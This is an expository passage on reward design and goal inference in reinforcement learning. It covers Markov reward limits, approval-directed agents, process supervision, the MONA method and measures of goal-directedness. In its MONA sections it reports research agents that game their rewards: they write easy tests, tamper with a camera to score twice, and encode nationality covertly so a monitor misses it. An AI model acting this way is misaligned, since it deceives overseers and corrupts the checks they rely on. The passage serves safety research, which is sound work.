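Researchers have automated some of this work. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that converts a decision process with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) shows how to make the equivalent process as small as possible. One drawback it mentions is that the agent gets the reward only when the entire sequence has the required property, so the reward may come without warning at the very end. An agent that learns by trial and error would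 need something like shaping along the way. When nobody can write the rule down, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) has the agent run experiments to work out what the reward depends on. That paper argues that tasks with history-dependent rewards are more the norm than the exception, since people tend to describe a task as a sequence of milestones.

A reward for consistent spelling is a Markov reward if we count a language-model agent's record of its earlier steps as part of the state. But the agent then hardly ever sees the same state twice, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to others that are only similar. This approach also fails if the harness leaves the first page out of its summary before the agent begins the second.

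### Five axioms, and the one a vague aim breaks

If memory can rescue the spelling example, perhaps it can rescue every aim. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what an aim must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat an aim as a set of preferences between runs, or between gambles over runs, and list five axioms:

1. *Completeness.* For any two runs, one is better or they are equally good.
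2. *Transitivity.* If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. *Independence.* If X is better than Y, then a gamble that gives X or Z is better than one that gives Y or Z at the same odds.
4. *Continuity.* If X is better than Y and Y than Z, there are some exact odds at which a gamble between X and Z is just as good as Y.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step t in front of two runs multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1.

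The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that preferences obey them exactly when some utility function u represents them. In terms of u, the fifth axiom requires that

u(t then X) − u(t then Y) = γ(t)[u(X) − u(Y)].

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express the aim if and only if all five axioms hold. The spelling aim breaks the fifth, because a British second page is better than an American one after a British first page but worse after an American first page. Multiplying the difference in value between the two second pages by a discount between 0 and 1 cannot reverse which one is better.

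The first four axioms are enough if rewards may depend on history. We can score each step by the utility it adds, which is the utility of the record including the step minus the utility of the record before it. Over a run these differences add up to the utility of the whole. So if the woman writing the history of her town could put a number on every possible draft, finished or unfinished, she could also put one on every sentence. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or an observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, since in general it requires a complete record. But the reward still exists, so dividing a run into steps doesn't by itself make an aim inexpressible.

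A vague aim usually violates completeness. If the writer's idle Tuesday is neither better nor worse than a working one, and not equally good either, she has no utility function over drafts, and a longer memory won't give her one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about values that have no common measure, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They would keep using rewards, but they want researchers to recognize the assumptions involved in writing an aim as a reward function and to consider other ways of describing it.

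How much this matters depends on what we require of the scores. Bowling and colleagues require them to reproduce the writer's preferences exactly, including where she has none, and no single number can do that. In the 2021 study, Alice could leave policies unranked, and the reward function could rank those policies in any order. By that standard, scores can often express an incomplete aim, but they also contain preferences that nobody has. This may be harmless. If ten different books would all satisfy the writer, a score that favours one of them will still lead to a book she likes.

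An even weaker requirement is that one particular acceptable policy scores highest. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that this is always possible for a policy that fixes one action for each state. A trainer can give the agent a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and 0 for any other. Similarly, the writer could give a point to each sentence that appears at the right place in some excellent history of the town, but she would need to have the book first, so these scores would not help her write it.

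### Several goals, caution and open doors

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training on a complicated task rarely finds the best policy, so the trainer has to choose among the others. They show that, by this standard, three familiar kinds of aim can almost never be expressed as a single Markov reward.

*Several goals at once.* Suppose each of two releases can improve either a project's stability or its features by one point, and the owner judges the result by the lower of the two totals. The possible results are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and she wants (1, 1). A weighted sum with weights v and w gives these results scores of 2v, v + w and 2w. The middle score is the average of the other two, so no weights can make it higher than both. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward function can replace several, a weighted sum of them can. This excludes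 most other rules people might use, such as putting safety strictly first or maximizing features once the project is stable enough.

Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this caution with a curve on which each extra point counts for less. But if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then the returns of one are the returns of the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. This rescaling doesn't make an agent more cautious, so the trainer can't build the curve into the step rewards.

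Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent needs memory. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its aim is to maximize the average total minus k times the variance. Always adding 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25k. Adding whatever brings the total to 1 scores exactly 1, which is better when k is more than 2. To do this, the agent has to know the first number, and once the state includes that number, a Markov reward can pick out the right policy.

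That still doesn't make the whole preference expressible. With k = 3, this agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but it values an even chance of 1 or 0 at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so it prefers a certain 0 to that gamble. This violates independence, and it would do so even if the agent remembered more about the run.

*Keeping options open.* An owner might tell her agent never to do anything it can't undo. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*, because they concern what the agent could do and not only what it does. The same delete command can be undone in a project with backups but not in one without. Someone who knew a project well could penalise each of its irreversible actions, but no single reward function would be right for all projects. Abel and colleagues found the same limit with a much simpler task, in which the agent should take one action in one state and another in the next.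 They created a second environment by swapping the effects of the two actions. Rewards for being in a state could express the task in either environment, but no single set of these rewards could express it in both.

These are all limits on Markov rewards. Learning agents can still manage such tasks, and Skalse and Abate cite specialised algorithms for each kind. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows how much several step scores can express when each has a required minimum total. This method can express the spelling aim without any memory. Ignoring the discount, suppose the first score gives +1 for British spelling on the first page and −1 for British spelling on the second. The second score reverses these signs, and both totals must be at least 0. The consistent policies total 0 on both scores, and each mixed policy falls below 0 on one of them.

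Miura proves that scores and minimums of this kind exist for any set of acceptable policies without random choices, as long as no unacceptable policy behaves just like an acceptable one. The restriction to policies without random choices matters because the minimums apply to expected totals. An agent that tosses a coin for each page has an expected total of 0 on both scores, so it passes even though its pages match only half the time.

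### Choices without a best option

Adding up several goals with fixed weights sets an exchange rate between them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise can't recognise cases in which there is no such rate. Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, but they weren't equally good either. A slight improvement to one of two equally good options makes it the better one, but a slight improvement wouldn't have settled his choice. Philosophers call this the *small improvement test*, and they call such options *incommensurable*.

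An agent that gives each option a single number must rate one of any two options higher or rate them equal, so it can't treat them as incommensurable. Some agents instead list every option that no other option beats on every goal, known as the Pareto front. Wang objects that this list includes too much, because two options can both be on it even when one is far better than the other or the person is indifferent between them. The list doesn't show which is the case.

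Wang sketches a remedy in which the agent has several sets of weights, each a reasonable view of the trade-off, and prefers one option to another only if it scores higher under every set. Suppose one plan for the software project scores 10 for stability and 4 for features, and another scores 4 and 10. With weights of 0.6 for stability and 0.4 for features, the first plan wins by 7.6 to 6.4. With the weights reversed, it loses by the same margin. Raising its stability score to 11 changes the results to 8.2 against 6.4 and 6.8 against 7.6, so the agent still prefers neither plan, as the small improvement test requires. With a single set of equal weights, the plans would have tied at 7, and the extra point would have made the agent prefer the first.

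This proposal weakens Wang's claim that optimisers are by design unable to recognise hard choices, since each member of the panel is an ordinary optimiser. Wang's argument still holds for agents with a single score. Wang doubts that it applies directly to language models, because they predict text and don't optimise over the options they write about, but adds that no study has shown that they can tell incommensurable options from equal ones. Wang thinks behaviour alone can't settle this. That view seems too pessimistic about equality, since an experimenter can improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choice changes. It is fair about telling incommensurability from uncertainty, because a model that was merely unsure which option was better might not change its choice either.

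An agent with a panel of weights can make a series of permissible switches and end up with a plan that scores lower under every set of weights than the one it started with. Suppose it begins with the improved plan, at 11 and 4. It may switch to the plan with 4 and 10, which scores higher under one set of weights, and later to the original plan with 10 and 4, which scores higher under the other. An agent with a single fixed weighting would never do this, because each switch would have to raise the same score. The agent with a panel can avoid it by refusing any plan that scores lower under every set of weights than one it has already given up. But it then has to remember the plans it gave up, because the two plans on offer are not enough to determine whether the second switch is allowed.

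## Does training on one step at a time keep long-term aims out?

Some AI safety researchers would rather not build an agent that compares whole plans, because it may be pursuing the wrong long-term goal, and the better it plans, the harder this may be to notice. They propose training an agent only on the step it is about to take, hoping it will have no reason to acquire a goal beyond that step. But if the owner of a software project wants it to be in good shape in three months, someone still has to plan ahead.

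### Foresight in the rating

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an *approval-directed agent* called Arthur, with a human overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

Suppose the owner of the software project is the overseer. On the Monday after the release, the agent could repair the unreliable test, close some old bug reports or do nothing. She would rate the repair highest, because she wants people to be able to work on the project next year. The agent makes the repair because it predicts that rating. It doesn't need a description of a healthy project or to care what happens on Tuesday. If her ratings are this sensible every day, the agent's steps will serve her aim for three months, even though the agent represents no such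 aim.

This suits vague aims, because the owner doesn't have to say in advance what "good shape" means. If the agent thinks of an ugly repair that works, she can decide then whether it is good enough. In a note on Arbital, Christiano calls such agents *act-based* and says they serve their users' short-term instrumental preferences. The owner's wish to have the test repaired today is one such preference, since she wants the repair only for the sake of the project.

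Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail less badly than agents with goals. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless agent, whereas a badly specified goal may produce an agent that works hard against its user. The drawback is that Arthur only does what looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, for example, he plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

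The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and knows that Hugh can tell whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because it takes only a few minutes longer, Arthur takes the detour.

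Christiano argued that if the overseer is coherent, the steps he rates highly will add up to behaviour he approves of. Tenenbaum's baker is a reason to doubt this. Like the baker with the radio, a sensible owner who rates each week separately could approve of postponing work on the outdated component every time. She can avoid this by checking the record before she rates a step and by adopting a policy, such as giving a third postponement a low rating whatever the excuse. The overseer therefore still has to take the long view in this scheme.

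### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

Christiano described how an agent might choose. Trainers face a related decision, because they can reward a system for the final result (*outcome supervision*) or for the individual steps that lead to it (*process supervision*). Much of the early work used mathematics problems, where people can check both the steps and the final answer.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, distinguished wrong final answers from errors in the reasoning. Rewarding outcomes was enough to reduce wrong answers and needed fewer human labels. Feedback on the steps (process supervision), or something close to it, helped reduce errors in the reasoning. They recommend rewarding outcomes when these can be measured reliably and completely, and steps otherwise. By that rule, a vague aim such as having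 a project in good shape calls for process supervision, since nobody has a complete measure of it.

A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues compared the two methods for training a *verifier*, a model that judges another model's solutions. A verifier trained on outcomes gets credit for accepting a solution with the right answer, even if the reasoning was wrong. In one experiment, they sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and had a larger verifier label them in place of people. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8%, and adds that labeling the steps by hand took a great deal of work.

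Mathematics is well suited to training on one step at a time, because a solution in which every step is valid can't end in a false answer. An action such as switching off a test isn't valid or invalid in this sense. Even in mathematics, a series of valid steps can fail to solve the problem, so a trainer may want to reward steps for being useful as well as correct.

### Rewards for progress

One way to do this is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of getting the new component in place before it reads the old code, 60% afterwards, and 90% once it has written the new component. If it then switches over successfully, the chance becomes 100%. Its progress rewards are

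0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6.

If the switch fails permanently, the last reward is −0.9 and the total is −0.4. Either way, the total is the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting 0.4, because everything in between cancels, as it did in potential-based shaping. An agent trained on the whole sum therefore has the same aim as one rewarded only at the end, but it receives feedback earlier.

*AutoPSV* (2024) obtains such scores without asking people to judge each step. It first trains a model on final answers only, so that the model's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. It then computes the relative change in this estimate from one step to the next, so a fall from 60% to 30% is a change of −50%. It applies a threshold to these changes to locate the first error in a solution.

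*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) suggests that scoring steps and scoring outcomes are less different than they seem. It proves that, if the data cover the possible runs well enough, learning from outcomes requires no more data than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the run. It also proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward.

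This helps trainers who can't afford step labels, but it weakens the hope that scoring steps will keep long-term aims out. If the final check on the software project is a green status page, a step that makes it easier to fake a green page later will raise the chance of passing, so it will earn a progress reward immediately. An agent that cares only about its present reward would still have a reason to take that step.

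### MONA

*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call a hack *multi-step* when it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Such hacks are hard to catch because each step may look harmless. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains agents without rewarding them for setting up such a hack, even one that nobody would have noticed.

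In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximise the return from the present step onward. Under MONA, it learns to choose the action at step t that maximises only

rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, explains in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward mostly concerns outcomes, so it is often zero in the middle of a plan. The approval has to supply the foresight. In practice, the trainers cut each run into single steps and train on each step as if it were a complete run. A reward at the second step then never strengthens the choice made at the first.

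The component task shows how this can work with an imperfect overseer. Suppose the owner approves of each step according to what she could make of the resulting situation herself, and she drops the job half the time before the last step. The values from the earlier table for an agent like her are 3, 4 and 5, so her approvals give these scores:

| Step | Immediate reward | Approval | Total | Total for stopping instead |
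|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the old code | −1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Write the new component | −1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Switch over | +10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The agent takes all three steps and earns 8, while the owner would have averaged 3. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, if training works perfectly, approvals of this kind always lead to a policy at least as good as the overseer's own. If the overseer gives approvals with perfect foresight, they lead to the best policy. But if the owner always gave up at once, studying the code would again score −1, and her agent would never start.

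### Three experiments

In the two experiments with language models, Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same rewards at each step. The agents differed only in whether a later reward could affect the training of an earlier step. Both agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both tasks had two steps.

In the programming task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a small problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve,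 and they warn that this may have affected what it learned.

In the loan task, the agent rewrote an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

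0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

The MONA agent came close to this limit, and the ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. This sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but hardly affected the MONA agent's. The ordinary agent had learned to pass the nationality on to itself in a form that the monitor missed.

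The last experiment used a much simpler agent and a longer task. On a grid of four by four squares, the agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, but an agent that interfered with the camera could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent study that has not been through peer review, gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

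| Training | Interfered with the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

This version of MONA had ideal approvals, computed from a policy that already did the task properly. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and tampering became more common as that number rose. When they added noise to the approvals, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well, but there was often still a range of settings in which it did the task without tampering.

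These experiments are good evidence that cutting the link between later rewards and earlier steps can matter. The agents with ordinary training also had process supervision, and it did not stop them from learning multi-step hacks. However, Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks so that a multi-step hack would be available and rewarded, so the results don't show how often one would arise in ordinary work.

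### What it costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise the total. Some of the lost reward would have come from hacks, which the method is meant to prevent. But some may have come from good strategies that no overseer would have recognised. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be very unlikely to have learned that move, because nobody would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring those systems and fixing bad behaviour would usually be enough.

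Good approvals may also be hard to get. Heath replaced the ideal approvals in the camera task with ones from trained classifiers. The best version never tampered with the camera in the runs that Heath observed, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and thinks it had not learned enough. That seems right, but it makes the absence of tampering weak evidence of safety, since an agent that mostly fails at the task may not have learned how to tamper either.

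Basing approvals on actual results can bring the hack back, as the reasoning about progress rewards would suggest. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of a model make the decision and using its score as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to pass on the nationality in a way that influenced the fixed model. The researchers therefore want the overseer to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turned out.

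That condition is hard to maintain for long. An owner learns which repairs are worth making partly by seeing how earlier ones worked out. If the status page has always been green after her agent wrote undemanding tests, she may start to approve of such tests. Earlier outcomes then affect the training through her experience, even though no approval depends on the outcome of the step it rates.

### When short-sighted training produces far-sighted behaviour

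Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that an agent may act for the sake of later rewards even when its learning rule ignores them. Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

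Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward but subtracts 1 from the next, so an agent that always defects gets −½ a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. If the learning rule sets γ to 0, which gives later rewards no weight, we would expect the agent to defect, and simple learners did.

The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner inclined to cooperate now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to have a higher reward when the learners are compared. Selection therefore favours cooperators, even though each learner's own rule favours defecting. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

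Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, also failed, even without any selection. The learner mostly repeated its last move, so its rewards mostly came from the two cells of the table where both moves match, which give 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

Cooperating with oneself is harmless, but the same mechanism can reward an agent for changing its surroundings. Krueger and colleagues trained a program to predict which articles users would click in a simulated news service. Population-based training improved its accuracy sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This shows that the choice of training method can affect whether a program makes use of an opportunity to change its users. It isn't evidence about real news services, because the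 researchers built that opportunity into the simulation.

Something similar could happen to the software agent. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of it on single steps, then keeps the version whose projects look best after three months. No version received a reward for the three-month result, but the company has selected for it, and a version good at keeping status pages green would have an advantage.

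To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions went to another. This brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level in most of the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. A supporter of MONA could also blame the selection and say that the company should choose between versions by the same step ratings it used in training. That would solve this problem, but few companies would release an agent without checking how its projects turn out.

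### Aims that come from elsewhere

The overseer is another source of long-term aims, as Christiano's scheme intends. If she cares more about the status page than the project, her ratings will lead the agent to serve the status page. The agent also has an incentive to make its present action look better to her than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, because their method deals only with hacks that take several steps. They argue that people can detect and prevent a bad step more easily than a bad plan, provided the steps are small enough to judge. If a single step covered a week's work, the agent could easily hide a plan inside it.

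The agent may also have had long-term aims before this training began. Language models learn by predicting the next small piece of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs, so training on small pieces evidently doesn't prevent behaviour that spans many of them. Farquhar and colleagues add that if developers manage to give a model a stable character, the model may pursue reward hacks that its later training never encouraged.

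Earlier habits can persist through training. In one set of runs in the loan experiment, the researchers reversed the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still passed the information on covertly, probably because the model tended not to mention nationality before the experiment.

In reply, supporters can point out that MONA can remove a bad habit as well as avoid teaching one. In another test with the camera, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that always tampered. It stopped tampering and learned the intended task in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed.

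But the approvals counted against that habit. Suppose a software agent starts training with the aim of keeping a status page clean, and every step its owner approves also helps to keep the page clean. The agent will get full marks throughout, and nothing in the training will push it towards a different aim. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive training would otherwise create for multi-step hacks, and they say explicitly that this doesn't guarantee an agent won't carry one out.

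## How far do a system's actions reveal its goal?

If an agent still aims at a clean status page after training, the owner of the software project would like to know before her three months are over. If she can't look inside the agent, she has to infer its goal from its actions.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward that a given policy would maximise, starting from the policy itself or from a set of runs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find the best policy for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000.

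### Too many rewards fit

Suppose an observer watches an agent replace the outdated component. It studies the old code, writes the new component and switches over, though it could have stopped at any point and received nothing more. Call the unknown rewards for the three steps r₁, r₂ and r₃. If the agent maximises its return, and we leave out discounting, then carrying on was at least as good as stopping each time:

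r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≥ 0,  r₂ + r₃ ≥ 0,  r₃ ≥ 0.

The observer learns nothing else from the run. The original rewards of −1, −1 and +10 pass, but so do many others:

- *0, 0 and 0.* If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same, so every policy is best. Ng and Russell pointed out that this reward fits any behaviour at all.
- *1, 1 and 1.* This agent likes programming and doesn't care whether the project gets a new component.
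- *0, 0 and 0, with a penalty for stopping.* These are the shaped rewards from the discussion of step scores, which lead to the same policy as the original ones.

The observer could require carrying on to be strictly better than stopping. This rules out a reward that is always zero, but not a reward of 0.001 for each step. Ng and Russell added tie-breaking rules, such as preferring a reward under which the observed actions do much better than the alternatives. Such a rule picks out one reward, but it isn't evidence that the agent is pursuing that reward.

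All these rewards lead to the same actions in the current situation, but which one the observer picks matters once something changes. If a colleague replaces the component overnight, an agent with the original rewards stops because it has nothing left to gain, while one that likes programming, or dislikes stopping, will find something else to rewrite.

So far the agent has made no mistakes. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without assuming that. They treated behaviour as the joint product of a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. Suppose the software agent leaves the unreliable test off for the whole three months. Each of these pairs explains that perfectly:

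| What the agent is after | How it turns that into actions |
|---|---|
| A clean status page | Without mistakes |
| A healthy project | Well, except that it forgets old notes |
| A status page full of failures | By always choosing the worst option for its own aim |
| Nothing | By following a fixed rule |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any explanation. For example, describing a fixed rule with no aim takes hardly more words than describing the behaviour itself.

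An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's mistakes. A common assumption is that the agent chooses better actions more often, with the probability of an action proportional to

e^(β × value of the action).

If β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. A positive β rules out an agent that always chooses the worst option. But forgetting old notes isn't a random slip, so an observer who expects only random slips will see the test stay off week after week and conclude that the agent wanted it off. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong assumptions of this kind among the known weaknesses of inverse reinforcement learning.

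### Moving the coin

Even an agent that makes few mistakes can mislead an observer. The standard example of goal misgeneralisation is an agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. It played CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the agent always started at the left of the level and the coin was always at the far right.

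Everything the agent did in training was consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. More training levels of the same sort would not have helped an observer tell which goal it had. If both goals would lead to the same move, seeing that move doesn't change the odds between them, and neither does seeing ten million such moves.

The researchers then put the coin somewhere else. The agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained on levels with coins in many places did go for the coin.

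Moving the coin showed clearly that getting the coin was not what guided the first agent. But "reach the end of the level", "reach the wall on the right" and "keep going right" all still fit its behavior in the new runs, and we would need other changes to the game to tell them apart.

### A score for a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points to any goal, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It is high when assuming that the system is pursuing a given goal predicts its decisions much better than random guessing would.

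Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end or the other. The mouse can tell which end and moves left or right. The calculation goes like this:

1. Draw a causal model, a diagram of what affects what. The position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose which variable to treat as the decision (the move) and which as the target (getting the cheese).
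3. Work out what to expect from a mouse that wants cheese. A mouse may be good or bad at getting it, so consider every level of success. For each level, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything more about the mouse. This leads to the formula with β again.
4. Find the β that predicts the real mouse best, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss.

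To judge a prediction, take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. For a single choice between n options the score is

the average of ln(predicted probability of the chosen option) − ln(1/n),

and for several choices these are added up. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction then gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the score is

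0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best prediction | Coin toss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 (ln 2) |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese every time, as in the last row, isn't doing so by accident either. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative and mention that one could put a minus sign on such a mouse's score.

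For tasks with many steps, one algorithm starts with some β, works backwards from the last step to find the behaviour that β predicts, and compares that behaviour's return with the real agent's. It raises β if the agent's return is higher and lowers β if it is lower, until the two match. When nobody knows what the goal might be, a second version also adjusts a neural network that represents the goal. It gives only a lower bound, because it may miss the best-fitting goal.

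Any measure like this needs to exclude trivial goals. An observer can always say that an agent's goal was to do exactly what it did, and that goal will predict its actions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer define goals only over the results of the agent's actions. The mouse's goal has to concern cheese, not moving left on Monday and right on Tuesday. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The software agent's goal should likewise concern the project rather than the list of commands.

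They tried the measure on a grid of four by ten squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. The more often an agent moved at random, the lower its score. They then took agents that behaved optimally and made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four:

| Squares that count as the goal | Score for the real goal | Best score found for any goal |
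|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real goal roughly halved, although every agent pursued its goal perfectly. When many ways of behaving would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The scores in the last column stay high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked as if those were their only goal.

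This makes a vague aim hard to detect. An agent can keep a software project in good shape in many ways, so one that pursues this aim faithfully may get a low score for it. The same agent may get a higher score for a narrow goal that its habits happen to fit, such as keeping the number of open bug reports below fifty.

They also show that if today's decisions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, an agent that scores well for a goal about next week must score at least as well for some goal about tomorrow. The owner therefore doesn't have to wait three months to see that her agent is directed at something. But the result applies only if her record of tomorrow's state includes everything that matters later, such as the note about repairing the test, and not just the colour of the status page.

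### Comparing a policy with random ones

The mouse's score depends on a candidate goal, or at least a set of candidates. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead whether a policy looks like the kind of thing that pursuing goals produces. They compare three ways of drawing a policy by lot:

- choose any policy at random
- choose a reward function at random, then a policy that is nearly optimal for it
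- do the same with a reward function that is close to zero almost everywhere, so that a good policy has to work towards rewards several steps away

A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under one of the more demanding methods divided by its probability under a less demanding one. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to predict which method a policy came from. If the two methods are equally common in the data and the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

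They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. They solved half of them for the best policy and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay in the same state. Policies with a high rating stayed put less and kept more states within reach. (They also report preliminary results for a small language model.)

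This method doesn't require a guess about the goal, but it doesn't identify the goal either. It also depends on which rewards the researchers consider typical. In environments like theirs, an agent meant to leave a stable system alone might look aimless because it stayed where it was. The comparison with distant rewards is the most relevant to long-term aims because it tests whether a policy gives up something now to reach a reward several steps later. Researchers would still have to show that it works outside such small environments.

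### Securing the outcome in advance

Anscombe's "Why?" questions show a person's purpose if the answers are honest. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn the idea into an experiment. An agent intends an outcome, in their sense, if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would call off the fire if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, but not if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

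An observer who can't see an agent's preferences can test whether it is pursuing an outcome by securing that outcome and watching whether the agent changes course. The CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it had not been running there to get the coin.

The owner of the software project could apply the test to the moment when her agent switches off the unreliable test. It may do this so that random failures stop holding up people's work, or to keep the status page clean. She can secure either result separately:

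| What the owner arranges beforehand | Agent that wants work to flow | Agent that wants a clean page | Agent for which either reason is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of this test no longer hold up work, but still show on the page | Leaves the test on | Switches it off | Switches it off |
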